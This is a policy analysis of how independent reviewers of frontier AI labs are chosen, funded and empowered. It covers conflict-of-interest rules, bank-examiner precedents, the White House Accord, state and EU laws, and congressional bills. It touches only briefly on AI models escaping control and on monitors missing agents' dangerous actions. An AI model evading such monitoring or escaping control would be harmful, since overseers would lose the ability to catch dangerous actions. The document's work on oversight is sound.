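Owning part of a lab through a broad index fund should not disqualify a reviewer. Once labs are listed, almost anyone with a pension invested in an index fund will own a tiny part of them, as many people already do through Google. Banning this would exclude nearly everybody for little benefit. The rule should focus on direct holdings and on funds that put a large share of their money into AI companies.

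The usual cap on income from one client is also difficult to apply when there are so few frontier labs. If a reviewer works for five labs and the cap is 15%, at least a quarter of its income must come from elsewhere. With a 10% cap, at least half must. This could be hard for a specialist such as Apollo Research, which argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the cap might need to be higher, or that audit firms could also serve AI companies outside the frontier.

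A firm can also stay under a cap on income from one client even if the office doing the review depends heavily on that client. Enron provided less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would easily have passed a 10% test. But Enron was a very important client of the Houston office, where the people responsible for the audit worked. A useful cap would therefore apply to the office or team as well as the firm.

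### The experience of bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's embedded team to bank examiners. Those examiners have more legal protection than METR does, yet official reviews after the 2008 financial crisis found that many supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal risk reports, meet managers and regularly examine one area in depth, such as a trading desk or a group of loans. They then give the bank confidential ratings and a list of problems to fix. Examiners generally can't own shares in the banks they supervise, and senior examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they recently oversaw. Lead examiners rotate every few years.

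In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what had gone wrong in its supervision. His report described excessive deference to banks and a culture that discouraged staff from speaking up. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. In 2013 an international team of supervisors that reviewed the OCC questioned whether examiners should have offices inside banks at all.

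Another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Washington Mutual, a savings bank, paid 12–15% of the agency's fee income. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency had done little to force the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008.

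Washington Mutual's supervisors had enough access to find the bank's problems and the legal power to act, but they still avoided a confrontation. METR's six embedded staff work with Anthropic employees every day and have no legal powers, so they have even more reason to avoid one. But METR, unlike bank examiners, publishes its findings, so outside readers may notice if its criticism weakens.

METR could reduce the risk of its reviewers becoming too friendly with Anthropic by replacing two of the six each year. Colleagues who never work at Anthropic could also read each draft and ask why the team had accepted particular explanations. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends that each lab host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would help because a second reviewer would probably notice if the first had become too friendly, which the first might not.

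### METR's donors, staff and free credits

SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* raises concerns about METR's social ties to the labs, its funding from donors who have invested in them, and its free use of their models. METR's disclosures confirm some of these ties but don't show that any of them changed a finding.

METR has social ties to AI labs. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR understands frontier models partly because of these careers. Past employment shouldn't disqualify the whole organisation,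 but a recent employee shouldn't lead a review of their former lab.

An exaggerated version of the accusation about donors has spread widely. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers the claim without evaluating it. It cites Forbes estimates that the donated holding is at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares did not literally go to that organisation.

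Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters. The list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so an indirect connection is still possible. But their absence makes the claim that METR ultimately relies on Moskovitz hard to accept without better evidence.

Links between METR's donors and Anthropic are easier to establish. METR lists grant recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who also invested in that round, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR supporter. Some of METR's donors work at Jane Street, which has also invested in Anthropic. The public can't easily tell who still holds these stakes or how large they are.

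A donor's investment is a weaker conflict than an evaluator's own shares, because the donor doesn't write the report and may have given for unrelated reasons. METR also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic shortly before Anthropic's planned listing. But donors can stop giving, so METR should disclose which of its large donors have significant stakes in labs. AEF-1 doesn't require this, according to Bak-Coleman.

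METR has tightened one of its funding rules. In an earlier post, Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and lab employees supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. Its conflict policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

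METR should also publish the approximate value of the free model use it receives from each lab, because a cap on income from one client is of little use if it excludes free services. Suppose a reviewer spends $20 million a year and gets another $5 million of free model use from one lab. That lab provides a fifth of the reviewer's resources, even though the reviewer's accounts show no payment from it.

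Keeping the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic on the review was the clearest breach of ordinary audit practice. An accountant who begins discussing a job with a client is supposed to tell the firm and leave the audit immediately. METR deserves some credit for disclosing the conflict, and losing one person would have hurt such a small project, but disclosure doesn't remove the evaluator's incentive to favor Anthropic. METR should have kept that person away from the conclusions and asked someone else to check any work they had already done.

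### Goodfire and Accenture

Goodfire is an assessor at OpenAI and also sells technology to AI developers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a story from The Information, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026 for more than $5 billion, over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire had announced in February. The companies didn't reach a deal, and Goodfire's management thought staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run.

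Within months, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its four assessors. Nothing suggests that the assessment was a reward, but Goodfire has a clear conflict of interest. Its owners could gain a great deal if OpenAI made another offer or became a large customer, and a damaging public report might make either less likely. OpenAI could remove part of the incentive to soften the report by committing not to buy or invest in Goodfire for two years after the assessment.

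Anthropic invested in Goodfire as part of its $50 million funding round in April 2025 (SVDaily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). IT之家 puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2% of the round, which is unlikely to give it much influence by itself. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the assessment. The possible sale to OpenAI seems a much larger conflict.

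Goodfire will help debug OpenAI's training runs. If it recommends a change and later assesses whether the training is safe, it will partly be assessing its own advice, so a different organisation should test whether its fixes worked.

Accenture's other business gives it a conflict of interest. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so a report that made customers worry about Claude could hurt its own sales. It also announced a partnership with OpenAI that month, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's main competitor.

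A cap on client income wouldn't disqualify Accenture. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so its fees from Anthropic could be very large and still come to less than 1%. But Accenture should not be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic under the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an embedded evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the lab.

Faculty, the AI business that supplies Accenture's evaluators, shouldn't lead a review of whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules, because it ultimately has the same owner as the consulting business that sells Claude. Accenture could argue that the two can work separately, and separate management and bonuses would help. But under audit law, an accounting firm can't escape a ban on other services by giving the work to another department. Faculty could still run clearly defined tests that another team repeats.

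### Strict rules and a small field

Applying every rule strictly would also exclude most of the people who best understand how labs train and monitor frontier models, because they have worked at a lab, and many own shares in one. The remaining reviewers could be independent but easily misled. METR has already struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising, Barnes told Business Insider, as reported in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

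Disclosure alone isn't enough, even though it keeps all these experts available. In experiments that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers inflated their advice more when they had to disclose the incentive, and the volunteers didn't discount it enough. Auditing a lab is very different from estimating the value of coins, but the result is a good reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict resolves it.

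A better approach would distinguish people who lead a review and decide its conclusions from people who supply technical help. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for cases where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. A recent lab employee could work as a subcontractor on a specific task but not lead the audit. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how to search the company's training records, and someone without those ties would decide what the results meant.

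The rules might look like this. The two-year periods are only a suggestion, since nobody has tested which length works best for AI.

| Tie | Could this person lead the review? | Could this person do a technical task? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct shares in any frontier lab | No | Yes, with public disclosure and a second person checking the work |
| Job talks with the reviewed lab | No | No, unless the talks have ended without an offer pending |
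| Left the reviewed lab within two years | No | Yes, but not to assess systems they helped build |
| Sold advice to the reviewed lab within two years | No | Yes, but not to assess that advice |
| A partner or close relative in a senior role there | No | Only on work unrelated to that role |
| Former colleagues or friends there | Yes, with disclosure and an outside reader | Yes |

The obvious way to evade these rules is to appoint a lead who signs whatever the expert with shares has written. Brundage and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. The lead would also need enough technical knowledge to challenge the expert. Otherwise, the expert would still make the important judgements despite the conflict of interest.

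Some conflicts will become easier to remove as the field grows. Reviewers could let new staff sell their lab shares over time, and make up some of the pay they give up. They could also train people from universities, government institutes and cybersecurity firms who have never worked at a frontier lab. In the meantime, a government institute could lend its staff for the most sensitive reviews. These steps won't produce many experienced reviewers within a few months, so some exceptions are unavoidable for now. Someone other than the lab or the reviewer should approve each exception. Each should also have an end date and a published explanation of why nobody with fewer ties could do the work.

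## What happens when a reviewer finds a rule broken or too weak?

A lab can ignore even a reviewer who has good access and no ties to it. A finding's effect depends on who hears about it and what they can do to the lab. The table lists the possible consequences from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | Effect on the lab | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Private note | It can fix the problem quietly, or not | Yes, in practically every review |
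| Publication | Embarrassment, and evidence for customers, investors and lawyers | Yes, within the limits the lab sets by contract |
| Report to a regulator | Someone with legal powers learns of the problem | In the EU, mainly through the lab itself; American reviewers have no general duty to report |
| Loss of a certificate or insurance | A weaker position in court, or more of its own risk to bear | Only in new and optional state certification schemes; no law makes AI labs insure against catastrophe |
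| Halt to release or training | Lost revenue, and perhaps a lost lead | Yes, but governments don't need a reviewer's finding to order one |

Governments can already stop a model, but the United States mostly lacks a rule connecting a halt to a reviewer's findings. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of American export controls. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If the government doesn't specify its criteria, a lab may not know what to fix, and an outside reviewer can't check whether the lab has fixed it.

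### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

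1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

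The third layer goes beyond checking paperwork, but it doesn't clearly cover whether the controls are strong enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the document names no common auditor or single testing method.

The Accord has no legal penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. However, IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes this line from the Accord's text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

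The companies got their first deadlines on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would presumably use. A lab in a hurry may name a firm it already works with as its auditor.

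Suppose an auditor tells the board committee that a lab's monitoring misses a tenth of its agents' dangerous actions. The committee could order repairs, or it could decide the risk is tolerable and hire a different auditor next year. Independent directors do act as a check on managers, and some will take such a warning seriously. But they work for the company, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in it.

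Competition makes this worse. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that companies which put safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. Amodei signed and welcomed the Accord, but he similarly argues, in an essay summarised in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

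### What publication can do without a regulator

Even if a lab can dismiss a reviewer, the reviewer has some power if it can publish its findings first. After METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock market filing that it had crossed its threshold. The review may not have caused that admission, but telling investors anything else would have been awkward.

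Publication matters more once a lab sells shares to the public, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts. A reviewer's report can show what the company knew and when. It can also help state officials enforce California's Senate Bill 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's understatement was literally true, so a case based on it would be hard to win, but without METR nobody outside the company could have questioned the statement.

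Publishing a reviewer's findings is least effective when a quick response is needed. A lab can release a model in a day, but lawsuits take years, and customers may not care about a risk that falls mainly on other people.

### Laws in force, and one that starts in January

The EU has the strongest penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. It can also examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

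The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the Act. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They give the AI Office any available reports from those evaluators. At least once a year, they must also assess for themselves whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they are following it, so the AI Office has to notice if a lab's assessment is too generous.

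American state laws rely more on disclosure.

| Law | Who is covered | Who reviews, and for what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office, for risk management; outside evaluators, for tests of models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers for most duties | No compulsory outside reviewer; the attorney general enforces publication, incident reports and the lab's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
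| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Auditors, and developers that choose an audit | Registered or state-approved auditors, for compliance with state law | None for going without an audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers for most duties | A state office, with a university centre, for the published framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

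If a reviewer concluded that OpenAI broke its framework in August by continuing some of Astra's training, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53. But no reviewer has to check whether OpenAI complied, and nobody has to report such a finding to the attorney general. An early version of the bill required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

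California's two newer laws regulate the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law to register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, and can't assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a higher, optional tier of independent verification organisations, which are private reviewers with a state credential. Developers don't have to hire either kind, but an audit can help a company defend itself if it is sued over harm from its AI.

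Registration was due to become compulsory in January 2029. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed them up, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked experts for recommendations within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the options included placing a verification organisation inside each frontier lab and having it verify the lab's safety framework against standards it considers adequate. Verifying frameworks against such standards would fill the largest gap in SB 53. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that a separate bill from state senator Josh Becker would require labs to devote a fixed share of their research to safety and have someone independent verify it.

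New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, but gives labs 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's attorney general can sue large developers for failing to file required reports or for making false statements, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Large developers must also regularly submit summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says current guidance makes these summaries quarterly.

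The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York will also have its own reviewers, at a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state office examine the frameworks that companies submit. It can presumably criticise a framework it finds too weak, but the penalties in the governor's announcement are for missing reports and false statements, so a lab might face no penalty for an honest but inadequate framework. Illinois will go further than either state on compliance when its compulsory audits begin in 2028.

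### Why fines for broken promises can weaken the promises

For a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while one violation of SB 53 would cost at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. If a new model accounts for a tenth of the lab's sales, delaying it for a week would cost about $38 million. A lab that cared only about money would pay the Californian fine rather than delay the model. Labs also care about their reputation and about the internal documents that a lawsuit might expose, so the law probably deters them more than the fine alone would.

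A larger fine would also give a lab's lawyers more reason to advise it to promise less, if the state punishes labs for breaking their own frameworks but not for writing weak ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives the example of Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful. The lab wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz concludes that labs will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real".

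A lab may have an innocent reason for keeping its more ambitious goals in a separate document from its legal commitments. It might want to avoid risking a lawsuit each time it narrowly misses a goal, and it might drop those goals if it had to put them in the legal document. But a reviewer who certifies that the lab complies with SB 53 could then be checking the less demanding document, so any compliance report should say which one it covers.

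A law has to set a minimum that the lab doesn't write, or labs can escape penalties by promising less. The EU sets one in general terms by requiring developers to reduce serious risks. The proposals in Congress differ mainly in who would set the minimum and who would check it.

### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Their bill would require annual compliance audits of large developers. Independent verification organisations, licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, would judge whether a developer's risk management was adequate. If a developer's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its work, and disobeying would carry civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios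 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In return, federal rules would override the state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since produced a revised bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

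The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the licensed organisations would probably have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as adequate. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verification organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models against government standards, including models a lab intends to use only internally.

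The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider the Act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the first full reviews under the Act might concern models several generations newer than those its drafters had in mind.

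| Proposal | Who would review | What the lab must satisfy | Strongest consequence | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private organisations | Review of its risk management, without binding federal standards | The government blocks a dangerous model | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Approval before release | No release without approval | Bill |
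| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the lab | Government standards, before internal or external use | The commerce secretary blocks a model; limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | Risk assessments, tests and safety thresholds | The government blocks training or use | Outline in an essay |
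| Anthropic's draft of October | Registered evaluators | Regular independent evaluation | A judge suspends a model | Draft shown to lawmakers |

A reviewer's uncertainty has very different effects under these proposals. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the law lets a lab release a model unless the government can show imminent danger, a reviewer with such doubts can't stop the release. If the lab needs approval first, the same doubts could justify a delay while it gathers better evidence. Requiring approval is safer when the possible harm is catastrophic and tests are poor, but it is slower, and a cautious official could keep asking for evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

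None of these bills is likely to pass soon in a strong form. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump opposes new AI regulation and can veto a bill. Congress would then need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects this to be hard at current levels of concern, but he thinks whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports might attract enough Republicans.

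### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei listed five elements that he thinks a federal law should contain:

- Developers would assess risks before training or using advanced models internally, as well as before selling them.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
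- Independent evaluators would work inside labs with employee-like access.
- A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Models could not go beyond set levels of capability until safeguards had improved to match.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports objections that this would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI altogether. Mowshowitz supports the principles but asks who would decide what a risk assessment must contain and how an audit's findings would be enforced. The major labs already test their models and use outside testers, so a law that only required both could change little.

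Anthropic is trying parts of the plan itself. It will test a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These steps show that a lab can slow down somewhat voluntarily, but nobody outside Anthropic could have required it to wait longer.

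The principles are much stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress a few weeks earlier. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

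The draft did give reviewers one useful duty, which was to tell the Commerce Department about any such imminent risk they found within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. But the rule apparently wouldn't require a report from an evaluator who merely couldn't rule out danger.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right, since the bill would rule out another suspension like the one in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI also considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but argues in comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they expected a president to use them against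 a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. But it would also benefit commercially from a law that made its models hard to stop, so its preference for a judge isn't neutral evidence that a judge is best.

The October draft would have overridden some state laws. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. Anthropic could clarify which position it holds by publishing a new draft.

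### Regulatory markets

Several of these proposals use private reviewers with a government licence. The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls it regulatory markets and developed the version for AI with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield's starting point is that governments understand AI less well than the labs do and write rules too slowly. Leaving the rules to the labs solves that problem but gives the public little control. Hadfield would therefore add private regulators between the two:

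1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve that result.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules, inspect developers and compete to do this well and cheaply.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients cause too much harm.

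A private regulator in this scheme writes the rules for labs and can change them when a new kind of model appears, whereas an ordinary auditor checks a lab against rules that someone else wrote. This makes private regulators a possible answer to weak safety frameworks. For example, one regulator might require 200 written questions about viruses. If another found that realistic laboratory problems revealed more, it could use those instead without waiting for Congress.

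The scheme works best when the government can measure results. For self-driving cars, it could compare injuries per million miles among the clients of different regulators. It can't do this for engineered pandemics, where a lenient regulator could look successful until the first disaster. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, for example by repeating some of their tests. It would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

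Connecticut is about to try a limited version. According to AI Frontiers, its consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot lasting several years. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully shield them. Developers don't have to take part. The pilot could show whether good reviewers apply and how often they refuse a certificate, but we won't learn much from it about whether competition prevents catastrophes, because there are so few frontier labs.

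### Private or government reviewers?

The main alternative is review by government staff, as in the SAFE AI Act. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, also favours government review of advanced models. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan combines government and independent review. The national standards institute would write the standards, government and independent experts would keep testing models, and independent auditors would check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

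Private reviewers have an advantage in skill. METR and Apollo Research already know how to look for hidden misbehaviour in frontier models, and they can hire without civil service pay scales, though they still struggle to compete with the labs' salaries. Governments know more about weapons and foreign intelligence, and can use classified tests. An executive order in June told federal agencies to develop such tests for cyberattacks and to set up a voluntary process that gives the government access to some models for up to 30 days before wider release, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains.

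Supporters of private review usually claim that it is also faster. That is plausible for updating tests, but the reviewing organisations must first be set up and licensed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster than building a private industry. It also warns about a framework under which CAISI must evaluate each model but can't block it, and developers may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. If the law made labs wait for the agency, understaffing would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

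A government reviewer doesn't need a lab's business next year, which makes it much more independent of the lab. But it may depend on a president who wants American labs to win a race with China, or who has a grudge against one of them, and the events of 2026 make both worries realistic. Licensed private reviewers are further from the president, though he could influence whoever grants the licences, and under most proposals the labs would still pay them. Since neither kind is fully independent, it would be useful to have both examine the most dangerous models and publish any disagreement.

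Government is better suited than a private reviewer to make decisions that bind a lab, because it is more accountable. Only a public authority should be able to order a company to stop training a model. A private organisation with that power could ruin a business by mistake, and voters could do nothing about it. Courts can review an official's order, and Congress can question the official. A private reviewer is better placed to criticise the government, for example if an agency keeps approving models despite bad test results.

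An agency's public authority is an advantage only if the agency explains its decisions. An order to halt work should state the rule, the evidence and what the lab must do before it can resume, even if some of the evidence stays secret. The lab should be able to appeal within days, and the halt should stay in force during the appeal if the danger is severe. The reviewer should also be able to appeal if it reports a serious danger and the agency does nothing.

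## How can the same rules bind established labs and newcomers?

An order to stop work harms a small lab more than a large one, because the large lab can keep selling its older models while it appeals. Routine reviews also cost a small lab a larger share of its revenue. In a hypothetical case where every lab had to buy a $10 million review each year, a lab with annual revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the review, and a lab with $50 million would spend 20%.

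Real reviews may cost less. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, which is at least 2% of the small lab's revenue. But if both labs pay the same price, it takes up 100 times as large a share of the small lab's revenue. The Czech commentator Kinský argues in *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu* that today's leaders can absorb each new fixed cost, while smaller labs may run out of capital before they have anything to sell. Measuring the cost against revenue exaggerates the problem for labs funded by investors. A lab that spends $300 million a year on development can probably find $10 million, whatever it earns.

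Exempting firms with little revenue would spare them the cost, but a lab with hardly any customers could still train a model that helps people make weapons. The auditing institute AVERI supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That would cover frontier labs with few customers, but it would also impose the 20% burden on any lab as small as the one in the example.

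### What should trigger a review?

A law can require a review based on a lab's revenue, its spending, the computing power it uses in training, what its models can do, or how it uses those models internally. The table shows how each trigger would apply to four difficult cases.

| Trigger | Rich lab with no product | Small lab with a very capable model | Developer of downloadable models | Foreign lab |
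|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Misses it | Misses it | Often misses it, because the model is free | Catches it if it earns enough |
| Spending | Catches it | Misses it | Catches a big spender | Catches it on paper, but its accounts are hard to check |
| Training compute | Catches it | Misses it if training was efficient | Catches a large model | Relies on the lab's own figures |
| Measured capability | Catches it if outsiders can test the model | Catches it if someone thinks to test it | Catches it, but too late if testing follows release | Catches models available to testers |
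| Internal use | Catches it if the lab reports honestly | Catches it if the lab reports honestly | Adds little, since most of the use is elsewhere | Nearly impossible to observe |

Legislators like revenue thresholds because companies already report their revenue. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definitions largely matched those in the state laws. The draft would have missed a lab like Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion although it had no product. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after the lab's co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

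One advantage of using training compute is that a lab can estimate it before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute required halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about an eighth as many. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall below the rule's threshold.

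Capability is closest to what the public worries about. A Senate bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. But nobody knows whether a model fits this definition until someone has tested it properly. If the lab does the testing, it also decides whether it needs a review, as Anthropic in effect did in August.

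A two-step rule would avoid most of these problems. Any lab that exceeded a fairly low threshold for compute or spending would have to let an outsider run a short standard test. If its model did well on dangerous tasks, the lab would need a full review. Revenue would affect only how much the lab paid. The regulator would also need the power to call in a model that fell below both thresholds, for example after a surprising benchmark result or a tip from an employee.

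The EU already has part of a system that could bind both established labs and newcomers. It presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can place models below that threshold in the same category.

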